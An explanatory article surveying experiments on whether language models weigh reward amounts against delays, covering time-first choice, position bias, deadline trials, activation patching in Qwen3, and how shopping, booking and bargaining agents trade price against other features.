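When both rewards arrive on the same date, the model takes the larger one at least 93% of the time, whichever is listed first, even when the larger reward is 27,000 tokens. So it can compare amounts, and it doesn't seem to treat large rewards as implausible.

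When the two offers are identical, the model picks the first one 60% of the time, a position bias of 0.4 in log-odds. In the other rows, it picks the later reward less than 50% of the time in both orders, so position doesn't explain its preference for the sooner reward.

**Amounts.** At a delay of one month, the share averaged over the two orders is 22% for 1,050 tokens and 22.5% for 27,000. The 90% interval for the change, −2.2 to +3.2 points, is within the 5-point bounds, as are the intervals for one day and one year. If the model responded to amounts as it does when the dates match, the share at one month would have risen to about 60%.

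When the dates match, raising the varied offer from 800 to 1,050 tokens increases how often the model chooses it from 3% to 95%. When the varied offer comes a month later, the rate stays at 22%, even when that offer is the larger of the two.

When the surface is fitted with the logarithm of the amount instead of the premium, *b*₀ is about −1.0, *b*_d is −0.10 per month and *b*_p is 0.01, which is the time-first pattern.

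**Held-out trials.** The tester fits the four candidates to the trials with different dates, leaving out the 27,000-token column, and then uses each one to predict the answers in that column. The mean log-probability per answer is −0.69 for both random answering and position, about −0.51 for exponential discounting and −0.48 for time-first choice. Over 3,840 answers, the difference between the last two makes the data about *e*¹⁰⁰ times as probable under time-first choice as under exponential discounting.

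The reason is in the one-day row. When the amounts are equal, exponential discounting makes the log-odds proportional to the delay. A chooser who minds a one-year delay this much would hardly mind a one-day delay, and would take the later reward almost half the time instead of 30% of the time.

Hyperbolic discounting allows a smaller difference between a day and a year, but it also limits how large the difference can be for a given sensitivity to amounts, 1/μ. The log-odds fall by 1.3 between the two delays. Because a year is 365 times as long as a day, the hyperbolic formula can produce this fall only if 1/μ is at least 1.3/ln 365, or 0.22. With that sensitivity, the share at one month would rise from 22% at 1,050 tokens to at least 36% at 27,000 tokens, but it does not.

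The tester can therefore classify this model as time-first for delays between a day and a year and for rewards up to 27 times as large. If the one-day row had looked like the same-date row, the model would be treating dates a day apart as equal, as in a lexicographic semiorder. If the share in the one-day row had instead climbed gradually from 30% to 90%, the model would be weighing amounts against short delays and ignoring amounts when the delay exceeded some cut-off between a day and a month.

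## What later models do

There is no good evidence that any later model chooses by date alone across a range of questions. The closest is Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. When it wrote out brief reasoning first, it often took money today rather than twenty times as much a week or more later. But in a different experiment, it nearly always waited almost ten years for a fivefold return. Most other models either respond to amounts or give answers too irregular to classify.

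### Models that respond to amounts

OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 due one to sixty months later. Its indifference points fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. GPT-4o therefore weighs amounts against delays, at least when it chooses between two options. A model that chose by date alone would have taken the $1,000 even over $30,000 due in one month. The comparison with other models is less useful because it excluded every model without a consistent curve, and so any that chose by date alone.

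Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. The larger sum was $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000, which implies an interest rate of about 18%, 33% or 40% a year. In some trials, the prompt set no deadline for the money. These trials vary the amount and keep both dates fixed, as a test for time-first choice should.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 waited for the 100,000 dollars in 62.5% of these trials, and for each of the two larger sums every time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the share rose from 81% to 100%. Each amount had only 32 prompts, so the rise for Opus is a difference of six answers. But both models mostly waited at every amount, whereas a model that put time first would mostly have taken the 20,000 dollars.

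Two versions of Qwen3-4B waited for even the smallest sum at least about 94% of the time, so a larger sum could make little difference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe most of the 30 models as stuck near one extreme or the other. A model that always takes the 20,000 dollars behaves as a time-first chooser would, but with a ten-year delay, so does anyone with a discount rate above 40%, only slightly more than the median human estimate of 37%. These refusals to wait are therefore weak evidence that a model puts time first.

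Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose whichever option was listed second. It waited in 94% of trials when the later reward was listed second and 17% when it was listed first, for an average of 55%. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders instead gives an underlying share of about 64% for the later reward. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also favoured the second option. Neither model had the consistent majority for the sooner reward that the definition of time-first choice requires.

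### Refusing twenty times as much

Qwen3-4B's results depend heavily on how the question is asked. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave it the 27 questions from their tipping-point searches, first with the original amounts. They told the model it was a 35-year-old with a stable job, so its answers show how it chooses in that role.

The questionnaire gives an estimate of *k*, the steepness of hyperbolic discounting, measured per day. A reward loses half its value after 1/*k* days.

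| Chooser | *k* per day | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Human comparison group | 0.013 | 77 days |

By this measure, the models are five to eight times less impatient than people. A time-first chooser would have taken today's money in all 27 questions and received the highest possible *k*, so the low estimates are evidence against time-first choice in all four models.

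When Qwen3-4B answered immediately, the searches succeeded on 26 of the 27 questions and gave a median *k* of 0.018. This is higher than the human figure and seven times the questionnaire estimate. The two methods give different results on whether the model is more patient than people, but both indicate that it responds to amounts.

When the model reasoned briefly in writing, only ten searches succeeded. It preferred, for example, 19 dollars today to 380 dollars in 53 days, and it justified such choices each time with nearly the same sentence about "immediate access" to the money. In the role of a heroin patient, it had a tipping point on just three questions, and it took 20 dollars today over 400 in a week.

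Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, which is twice the size. It raised the number of tipping points from eight to twelve in the default role and from nine to thirteen in the patient role. When the model reasoned first in the patient role, it chose to wait in 22 of the 27 original questions, sometimes on the grounds that waiting would help its recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for 54 dollars it could have had at once.

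As that answer shows, a missing tipping point does not always mean the model refused to wait. In this condition, 14 questions had no tipping point, but the model had taken today's money in only five of the original 27. In at least nine of the 14, it chose to wait for the original offer, and the search found no amount low enough to change its choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the smaller model's failed searches to the opposite habit of always taking today's money.

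On some questions, Qwen3-4B with reasoning does seem to choose the earlier reward regardless of size. It chose 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week, which no plausible rate of impatience explains. But the experiment never offered both rewards on the same date, so it can't rule out that reasoning made the model worse at comparing amounts in general. The sooner reward was also always available today. Moving both dates a month into the future would show whether the model avoids later dates or is drawn to the word "today".

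The investment trials suggest that the refusals are not a general rule, since a chooser that always put dates first would have refused the investment as well as the 620 dollars. When there was no deadline, Qwen3-4B waited for the ten-year payout 97% of the time in its built-in reasoning mode and 99% of the time without it. It might have waited because the sooner payout was still six months away or because the prompts were about investing.

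### Surfaces without a clear order

*Sparks of Rationality* reports a different anomaly in Qwen3-4B. In its reasoning mode, the model required a smaller premium for longer delays. The choice surface's coefficients on delay and premium had the same sign, so a longer delay seemed to make the later reward more attractive. A time-first chooser would instead have a premium coefficient near zero. The same model followed expected value closely when choosing between gambles and sure amounts, so its trouble with delays is not a general inability to weigh amounts.

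Qwen3-8B behaved more as discounting predicts, requiring a larger premium for a longer delay whether or not it reasoned first. Most of the other models, including versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, had no orderly surface. An irregular surface could come from noise, position bias or a poor grasp of the question, so it is not a sign of time-first choice. In a separate task about gambles with unknown odds, one version of Olmo 3 chose largely by the order of the options.

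Some of the offers, such as 35 dollars today or 85 dollars in a week, could have revealed a model that compares dates before amounts. An exponential discounter would refuse the 85 dollars only if it discounted money by a factor of more than 10²⁰ a year. It is difficult to separate the effect of the premium from that of the delay.

The first of two series used fourteen sooner amounts at each of three reward sizes and assigned the seven delays to them in rotation, so each delay came with only two premiums per size. Larger premiums also tended to come with shorter delays.

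| Series | Delay | Range of premiums |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 days | 31% to 143% |
| First | 180 days | 2% to 63% |
| Second | 14 to 42 days | 17% to 43% |

A model that tended to avoid long delays would therefore take the later reward more often when the premium was large, even if the premium had no effect on its choices. Fitting the effects of delay and premium together can separate them, but the result then depends on the shape assumed for the fitted surface. The second series avoids this problem by combining every pair of amounts with every pair of dates, but its premiums were modest. Neither series included rewards due on the same date.

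*Sparks of Rationality* also measures how well models satisfy continuity, the property that a time-first ordering lacks. The test uses gambles without dates, and its prompts include an instruction for the model to maximise its money. A model could pass the whole test and still choose by date alone when one reward came later than the other.

### Switch points and single questions

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* tested 12 models on its price list, using a dozen instructions. Some assigned a role, such as a finance minister or a person living through a disaster, while two others told the model to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". The main measure was how far those two instructions moved the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps over the delay. The scoring allowed a change of at most 0.33.

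Only DeepSeek-reasoner and xAI's Grok-3 Mini came close to this maximum, which requires a model to name rows near opposite ends of the list under the two instructions. When told to focus on the present, they therefore answered much as a time-first chooser would if it had to name a row. But they were following an instruction, and they became far more patient when told to think about the future.

GPT-4o's answers were scattered, and its discount factor moved in the wrong direction. Its discount curve was smooth when it chose between paired options, so the problem here may have been naming a switch point. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma 3 gave identical answers in every trial, which may have been just a default response.

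A DeepSeek model explained its answer as an estimate of where a typical person would switch, and changed it from row 7 to row 5 when asked again. A Qwen model gave a similar explanation and moved from row 5 to row 4. If these explanations are accurate, the row numbers reflect what the models have learned about human experiments and may differ from the choices they would make between two actual offers.

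*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes a choice between 100 dollars in 30 days and 110 dollars in 31 days. A model that reliably takes the 110 dollars is not following a strict rule of choosing the earlier date, at least when the delay is one day. Taking the 100 dollars would be harder to interpret, because the model might still wait the extra day for a larger reward, such as 1,000 dollars.

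### When ignoring the amount is correct

The trials in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded to amounts were part of a larger experiment about deadlines. In most of the prompts, Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the model to choose the option with the greatest benefit over a stated time horizon, from one month to fifty years. Each model answered 960 prompts, covering every combination of ten deadline conditions (one with no deadline), three amounts for the later reward, eight scenarios, two label styles and both orders of the options.

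If only money received by the deadline *T* counts, an amount *r* that arrives at time *t* has the value

$$V=\begin{cases}r & \text{if } t\le T,\\0 & \text{if } t>T.\end{cases}$$

With a deadline of two years, the $20,000 due in six months keeps its full value, and the payout due in ten years is worth nothing, whether it is $100,000 or $500,000. A model is right to ignore the size of the later payout in this case.

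A time-first chooser would give the same answer for the wrong reason. With a deadline of ten years or more, both payouts arrive in time, so a model that follows the deadline should switch to the larger reward, while a time-first chooser should stay with the sooner one. The table shows how often four models chose the ten-year payout.

| Deadline | Correct share | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
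|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0% | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 0% | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 0% | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 switched their choice at ten years, so neither was simply avoiding later dates. Other Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and OpenAI's o3 also gave the correct answer 95% to 100% of the time for deadlines of one to five years. Most open-weight models with about four billion parameters or fewer scored below 50%.

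Qwen3-4B, run without its reasoning mode, made the opposite mistake from a model that puts time first. It increasingly preferred the ten-year payout as the deadline moved from one year to five, even though ten years was still too late.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the model without the reasoning mode, chose the later reward close to 50% of the time because it mostly picked whichever option came first, whether the deadline was one, two or five years. The size of the later reward had almost no effect, which could be mistaken for a lexicographic rule if the order of the options were ignored. With no deadline, the model waited for the ten-year payout 96% of the time, and the order rarely affected its choice.

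Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models succeed by choosing the short-term option whenever the deadline is under ten years, without working out which payout would arrive in time. The switch at ten years can't establish this, because the long-term payout arrives in exactly ten years, so the correct answer changes there too. Better evidence comes from the smaller Claude models, which began to follow the order of the options at deadlines of twenty and fifty years. A payout in seven years with a deadline of eight would be a more direct test, since a model with a fixed ten-year cut-off would wrongly choose the sooner option.

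### Where in the network the choice forms

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to find where it chooses between the short-term and long-term options. The model processes text in 36 successive layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each position.

Their main method was activation patching. In one example, they used two prompts that were identical except that one included a sentence setting an eight-month deadline. The model chose 20,000 dollars in six months with the deadline, and 500,000 dollars in ten years without it. They then copied internal activity from the run with the deadline into the run without it, one layer at a time, to see where this changed the choice. The copied activity restored about a tenth of the difference between the two runs at layer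 20, and all of it by layer 24.

Across 71 pairs of prompts, the attention component in layer 24 had the largest effect of any attention component, and the MLPs in layers 31 and 35 also mattered. Four methods of locating the preference all placed it in layers between 17 and 35. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, which distinguished short-term from long-term choices with 99% accuracy at layer 26.

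The choice seems to form just before the model starts to answer. At the marker that ends the user's message, the model's internal activity was arranged by deadline length, but prompts that would lead to different choices still overlapped. Three tokens later, at the word that opens the model's turn, the prompts had separated into two groups. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat these patterns as descriptive because they did not formally test the separation.

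When neither prompt had a deadline, the effect came mostly from the attention parts of layers 21 and 22, and the MLPs contributed little. This comparison used only ten pairs. Across nine Qwen3 models, attention mattered most about 60% to 70% of the way through each network, but any single layer had a much weaker effect in the larger models. The choice may therefore be harder to locate in a frontier model.

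None of this shows whether the network uses the amounts. In the eight-month example, both prompts gave the same amounts before the deadline sentence, so copying the activity at those positions could not change anything. To test for time-first choice, researchers could patch between prompts that differ only in the later amount, once with the rewards on different dates and once with both on the same date. If the model chose by time first, the patch would affect the answer only when the dates matched.

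Rios-Sialer and colleagues also pushed the model towards long-term choices. They subtracted its average internal activity for short-term choices from that for long-term ones, and added the difference back into the network as it ran. Doing this at layer 22 made the wording of long-term options about 3.4 times as probable per token, relative to short-term ones, on 20 test prompts. At slightly higher strengths, the model's writing deteriorated.

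*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) applies the same technique to advice about money. The prompts ask whether a user should take one sum now or a different sum later. Some comparisons multiply both sums by the same factor, which tests for the magnitude effect but not for whether the model ignores the size of the sums when their dates differ.

### Which models remain untested

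Nobody seems to have published a replication of Goli and Singh's GPT-3.5 experiment, or a test of time preference in the latest generation of models (GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4). The table covers the main models that have some evidence.

| Model | Main evidence | Time-first choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Little response to amounts at long delays | Possible, not established |
| Qwen3-4B with brief written reasoning | No tipping point on 17 of 27 questions | On some questions, without a same-date control |
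| Qwen3-4B answering at once | Tipping points on 26 of 27 questions | No |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Waits without a deadline, follows position with some deadlines | No |
| Qwen3-8B | Larger premiums needed for longer delays | No |
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Choices between pairs respond to amounts | No |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Wait more often for larger sums | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Strong position bias without a deadline | No sign of it |
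| Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 | No orderly choice surface | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-reasoner, Grok-3 and Grok-3 Mini | Switch points from a short price list | Not properly tested |
| GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini 4 | None found | Untested |

Each "no" applies only to the delays and formats tested. The evidence for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, for example, comes from a single pair of dates nine and a half years apart.

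Results for older models are a poor guide to the newest ones. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 are the same size and from the same family, but with a five-year deadline, one chose the late payout 92% of the time and the other mostly chose whichever option was listed first. If a change in training can alter choices this much within one family, GPT-5.4's behaviour is not enough to predict GPT-6's.

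## What the pattern means for relying on a model's choices

A model that takes 1,000 tokens over 27,000 because they come sooner may prefer the earlier reward no matter how much larger the later one is. Or it may be unable to weigh date against size, and so choose by whichever is easier to compare. Goli and Singh describe GPT-3.5 in both ways. They say it has a lexicographic preference, but also that it is unable to trade off the two rewards reasonably.

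Having the model reason first or replacing it with a stronger one might remove the pattern if it comes from a failure to compare the rewards. If it comes from a preference, it could persist after both changes, and users would have to overrule the model's choices.

### A preference or a failure to compare

| Evidence | Points to a preference | Points to a failure to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Order, wording and language | Choices stay the same | Choices change |
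| Same-date control | Model takes the larger reward | Model often takes the smaller one |
| Stated reasons | Mention the amounts and explain why the date outweighs them | Omit or misstate the amounts |
| Reasoning before choosing | Choices stay the same | Model begins to respond to amounts |

Stable choices are weaker evidence of a model's priorities than they seem. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that when models choose between short answers and none is clearly best, they have strong, reproducible preferences for features such as length, alphabetical order and the sound of a word. A model could therefore choose "one month" over "thirty-seven months" every time because the phrase is shorter.

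Unstable choices do not always mean that a model has no preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that apparent inconsistency may come from a mixture of several coherent rankings. Suppose a model puts dates first in 78% of its answers and amounts first in the other 22%. It would take a larger, later reward 22% of the time, whether the reward was 1,004 tokens or 27,000, and it would always pass the same-date control. This constant share would look like time-first choice with some noise. But the share would drop to zero if the later reward were no larger than the sooner one, which would not happen with a noisy time-first chooser.

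Comparing weaker and stronger models may also help. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes experiments in which 20 models chose between tasks and then had to carry them out. The models tended to avoid tedious work, for example, and the more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. If time-first choice were a preference of this kind, GPT-4 should have shown it more clearly than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 responded to reward amounts.

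The more likely explanation for GPT-3.5's choices is that it failed to compare the rewards. It chose the smaller of two same-date rewards about a quarter of the time, and its willingness to wait varied greatly between languages. This explanation remains uncertain because position bias could account for many of the same-date errors.

### Whether models copy human impatience

A model might also favour early rewards because its training text describes many people who do. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and a Qwen model copy reported human choices. They invented two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that people preferred, for example, 26 Tenits to 28 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

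When the sure payment was also 10, 37.5% of the simulated participants took it in the currency people liked but not in the other. When it was only 5, 17% still did so, even though copying people halved the expected payout.

In a second experiment, the models read that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This choice isn't evidence of which currency people like, since anyone would take 28 over 26. The models copied the choice about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o ignored the amounts and concluded every time that people preferred Tenits.

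The same mistake could produce time-first choice. A model trained on many reports of people taking 500 dollars now over 550 in a year might learn that people prefer "now" without learning that the later sum was only slightly larger. It would then ignore amounts even though the people it copied did not. This is a conjecture, because Yechiam and Tarabeih put the reports in the prompt and did not study what the models had learned in training.

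The models copied a behaviour even when it was described as a bias. Without any research to read, GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. After reading the abstract of a paper that reported a human average of 1.96, it weighed them 1.79 times as heavily. With an abstract that reported 1.07, the figure was 1.04. The prompt told the model to use only the information provided, so some of this effect may come from following that instruction.

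When GPT-4o decided on a whole list of lotteries at once, it copied people only where gains and losses were equal and copying cost nothing. A similar list could help test how a model chooses between rewards with different dates. If a model refuses 27,000 tokens a day later when they are the only alternative, but accepts them in a list that runs from 1,050 to 27,000, it can trade time against money but doesn't do so when asked about that amount alone. The list may itself prompt the model to pay attention to amounts, so its answers would not show what it does unprompted.

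### Simulated survey respondents

If a model ignores amounts, a discount rate fitted to its choices does not describe how it chooses. Suppose the model chooses the later reward in 12% of trials at a delay of one year, whatever the amount. The log-odds formula can reproduce this constant share only if the noise parameter μ is so large that the amount hardly matters. But a large μ also weakens the effect of the discount rate δ, so δ has to rise to keep the share at 12%.

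| μ | Discount rate needed for a 12% share, when the later reward is barely larger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 630% a year |
| 5 | 2.1 million % a year |
| 10 | 45 billion % a year |

Each row fits the flat line better than the one above it, and there is no best fit, so the fitting software would return whatever value it had reached when it stopped. Goli and Singh therefore left GPT-3.5 out of their estimates.

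They do not recommend using GPT-4 to measure human patience either. Its discount rate was 119% in dollars, compared with 4% to 30% in the human studies they cite. In Danish kroner, it was 129%, compared with 25% to 28% for people. The ranking of languages by patience also changed considerably depending on the model and whether it reasoned first.

Goli and Singh suggest using models to find hypotheses and then testing them on people. In GPT-4's explanations, for example, risk and uncertainty came up about 20% less often in languages that require a future marker. Speakers of those languages may differ from others in their attitude to risk as well as their patience. A researcher can test this without assuming that GPT-4's own discount rate is realistic. In a 2024 press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, titled *New Research Provides Insights on How Generative AI Can Mimic Human Responses*,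 Goli repeats that using models in place of respondents could be misleading.

The case for measurement is stronger with newer models. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and GPT-5.4 which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in income, age at death, hardship at work and other details. The 2,907 people in the study made almost 30,000 choices. Their results were unpublished when GPT-5.4 answered, so the model could not have learned them.

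Two people judging the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person 66% of the time when it answered at once and 68% when it reasoned first. One reason for the higher agreement is that its answers are less noisy. It repeated its choice more than 90% of the time, while people repeated theirs 74% of the time when they saw the same pair again about four weeks later. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that the model identified the majority's true preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

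A model can predict people's choices better and still be worse at measuring how much they value something. The value of a longer life, in terms of income, is the effect of longevity on choices divided by the effect of income. GPT-5.4's valuation was about 45% above the human one when it answered at once and about 127% above when it reasoned first, even though it predicted individual choices better that way. Comparing the model with human data was the only way to tell which method to trust for which purpose.

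The study also found that GPT-5.4, when answering immediately, had an order effect about five times as large as people's and in the opposite direction. Two smaller OpenAI models did noticeably worse. Telling GPT-5.4 about each respondent's background and attitudes did not meaningfully improve its results, which suggests it captures a typical American better than it captures the differences between Americans.

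The stories don't test time-first choice, because they vary how long a person lives, not when a payment arrives. But income clearly affected GPT-5.4's choices, so the model does not ignore amounts in general. A researcher who wants to use such a model to estimate a human discount rate would need to show that it responds to amounts when dates differ, and then compare its answers with people's answers to the same questions.

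### Assistants that decide for users

An assistant has to suit a particular user, whose wishes it cannot observe directly. Reusens and colleagues point out in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that it infers them from the prompt, past behaviour and whatever else it knows about the person. When this information doesn't settle a choice, the model chooses according to its own tendencies.

Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, measured some of these tendencies in six models. They told each model that a user relied on it for every decision, and offered the user between 10 cents and 1,000 euros to put up with an inconvenience. The user might have to wait longer for an appointment, walk to a new location, go hungry until a delivery arrived, or receive a painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the sum, in euros, that each model accepted half the time.

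| Model | 60-minute wait | 5 km walk | 60 minutes hungry | Pain at half the user's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 2.57 | 2.15 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1.64 | 4.19 | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.82 | 4.03 | 5.93 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 22.25 | 23.18 | 148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 2.84 | under 0.10 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 8.57 | 52.47 | 4.77 |

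Most models refused offers below a fairly sharp price and accepted offers above it. They were weighing money against discomfort, though sometimes at absurd prices. Llama and Gemini accepted waits of up to five hours for about one euro. An assistant that chooses this way is not lexicographic, but it could still waste hours of a user's time.

Mixtral refused every sum up to 1,000 euros for pain at half the user's limit. It also refused 1,000 euros for a ten-kilometre walk, although it would accept less than three euros for five kilometres. This looks like a cut-off on distance, but some models rejected round sums such as 10, 100 or 1,000 euros while accepting sums close to them, so Mixtral may have refused partly because 1,000 is a round number.

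Llama required between 92 and 96 cents to wait an hour, however Cedro and colleagues reworded the English prompt. In French it required about six euros, and in Chinese it rejected even 1,000. Mixtral also rejected any sum for the same wait in Dutch and Chinese. A tester who used only English would have considered Llama the most stable of the six models.

Offers with no inconvenience serve the same purpose as a same-date control. Every model rejected or undervalued free money in at least one of the four scenarios, and some turned down as much as 1,000 euros for waiting zero minutes. When asked why, models often replied that such an offer was suspicious. When they reasoned before answering, these refusals became rarer in three models and disappeared in DeepSeek and GPT-4o. Refusals that disappear with reasoning are more likely to be mistakes than considered priorities.

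Reasoning did not make the prices more sensible. Mixtral's price for an hour's wait fell from about eight euros to 55 cents, and Gemini's fell below 10 cents.

### What newer booking and shopping agents pay for

More recent studies estimate willingness to pay, the extra price at which a chooser would be indifferent between having a feature and going without it. This measure is the counterpart of a discount rate. It can't be meaningfully estimated when the chooser ignores price, just as a discount rate can't be when the chooser ignores the size of rewards.

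In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave three models 240 choices between hotel rooms that cost 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night. With no information about the user, Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices implied a willingness to pay 849 dollars for access to the hotel club, about twice the human estimate of 437. When the user was on a business trip and the company was paying for everything, the figure rose to 92,562 dollars, almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the effect of price, so a figure this large mainly shows that price had almost no influence on the choice.

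When the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini took the cheapest room every time. A chooser who always puts price first would do this, but so would a student who valued all the extras together at less than 400 dollars, because the listed prices were 400 dollars apart. Pairs of rooms that differed by only 10 dollars would show whether Gemini would choose a slightly more expensive room for comfort.

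The value Llama 3.3 70B placed on club access also depended on the wording. It fell from 1,874 dollars to 864 when Reusens and colleagues removed the description of the included breakfast and cocktails. A seller could exploit this by describing a feature at greater length.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) compared 28 models on the same hotel bookings in New York. Five chose whichever room came first at least 88% of the time. The other 23 differed widely in what they valued. GPT-5.4 would pay 107 dollars for one more point in a hotel's review score, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano would pay 500. On identical tasks, the average price of the rooms booked ranged from 247 to 393 dollars a night, depending on the model. More capable models were more consistent, but capability did not predict whether they favoured price or quality.

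The closest parallel to time-first choice comes from shopping. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in an online shop. The models chose largely by customer rating, and price decided the choice when the ratings were equal. The more expensive product never cost over 50% more than the other, so a model that simply gave ratings a lot of weight could have made the same choices. By contrast, when Sun and colleagues varied price and quality separately, every model whose sensitivities they could estimate responded to both.

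### Agents that bargain

A time-first agent is easy to exploit in a negotiation. Suppose it holds a promise of 27,000 tokens in 30 days, and a counterparty offers to replace this with 9,000 tokens in 29 days. The agent accepts because the date is earlier. The counterparty then keeps making new offers, each time bringing the date forward by one day and cutting the amount by about two thirds. After nine swaps in total, the agent has 1 token due in 21 days.

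The time-first agent loses 26,999 tokens even though its preferences aren't cyclic, because its ranking sets no limit on how many tokens it will give up to get a reward a day sooner. Economists usually warn about cyclic preferences, which can arise from following a lexicographic semiorder. Someone with cyclic preferences can be led through a series of trades back to where they started and charged at every step.

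The counterparty could even have started by offering 1 token in 29 days. Gradual steps only help it get past a human supervisor who would notice a sudden loss.

An agent with a discount rate of 200% a year, which is extremely impatient by human standards, would be much safer. It would accept no less than 26,919 tokens to be paid one day earlier, and over all nine days the counterparty could talk it down only to about 26,278.

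Noise in the agent's answers gives little protection, since a counterparty can repeat an offer. If the agent takes the earlier date 78% of the time and each answer is independent, it will accept at least one of three identical offers 99% of the time. Comparing each offer with the original promise doesn't help either, because 1 token in 21 days is still earlier than 27,000 in 30. To avoid such trades, the agent needs a minimum acceptable offer that it can't change.

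*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports a related weakness in a simulated market, where buying agents usually accepted the first proposal they received. This gave fast sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. These agents responded to when an offer arrived rather than when it would pay out, but a seller could exploit either habit without making a better offer.

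Agents can also be too slow. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies bargaining between a buyer and a seller when delay is costly. The agents needed about three rounds to agree, while fully rational bargainers would have needed one or two. Their deals captured about 95% of the possible gains before subtracting the cost of delay, but only about 66% after subtracting it. An agent that put time first would have settled sooner, though perhaps on very bad terms.

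### When a strict priority is right

For some requests, an assistant should ignore the size of the reward. For example, it should refuse to reveal its user's password whether it is offered 1,000 euros or a million. Mixtral's refusal to accept pain on a user's behalf might be a defensible rule of this kind, although the same model would let the user go hungry for an hour for less than 10 cents.

Ignoring amounts is also justified when the larger one would miss a deadline, as in the investment trials where the larger payout came too late. But a user's need for money within six months is no reason for an assistant to take 1,000 tokens in one month over 27,000 in two, even if the assistant cites that deadline.

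A justified priority therefore depends on something outside the ranking, such as a deadline, a law or an instruction from the user, and the choice should change when that does. Gemini met this standard in the hotel experiment, where it chose the cheapest room every time only when the user was a student on a tight budget. It may have followed the instruction too literally, though. Reusens and colleagues note that even careful travellers may pay a little more for comfort, and that a refundable booking can save money later.

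The priority should also apply only where the reason for it applies. A rule against sharing passwords gives an assistant no reason to refuse a larger payment that arrives a day later. A user's limited patience also doesn't explain why Llama would accept an extra hour's wait for 96 cents when asked in English but not for any amount when asked in Chinese.

The user has the final say on matters of taste, and the best way to ask about a preference is to state what the user would give up for it. Many people would say they prefer to get a reward early, but far fewer would agree to give up 26,000 tokens to get it one day earlier.

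### Checks before delegating

A few trials can reveal most of these problems before a model makes decisions that matter. Establishing that a model chooses by time first still requires testing the full grid of amounts and delays.

| Trial | What a reliable assistant does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order and labels of the options | Chooses the same offer | Position bias |
| Offer more money on the same date, or money for no inconvenience | Takes it | Trouble comparing amounts, or suspicion of the offer |
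| Offer 27 times as much one day later, with no deadline | Takes it | Time-first choice, or suspicion of large promises |
| Add, move or remove a deadline | Changes its choice only when the deadline requires it | A habit unrelated to the deadline |
| Repeat in every language users will write in | Makes much the same choices | Results from one language do not carry over |
| Offer earlier dates for ever smaller sums | Stops at the user's minimum | The agent should not negotiate alone |

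The order check should come first, because a model that chooses by position has no other preferences to measure. Kireyev excluded any model that picked the first-listed option more than 85% or less than 15% of the time. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that telling shopping agents to disregard position weakened the position effects but did not remove them. Telling the agents that the user was price sensitive made them respond much more strongly to price, so a clear statement of what the user cares about can help.

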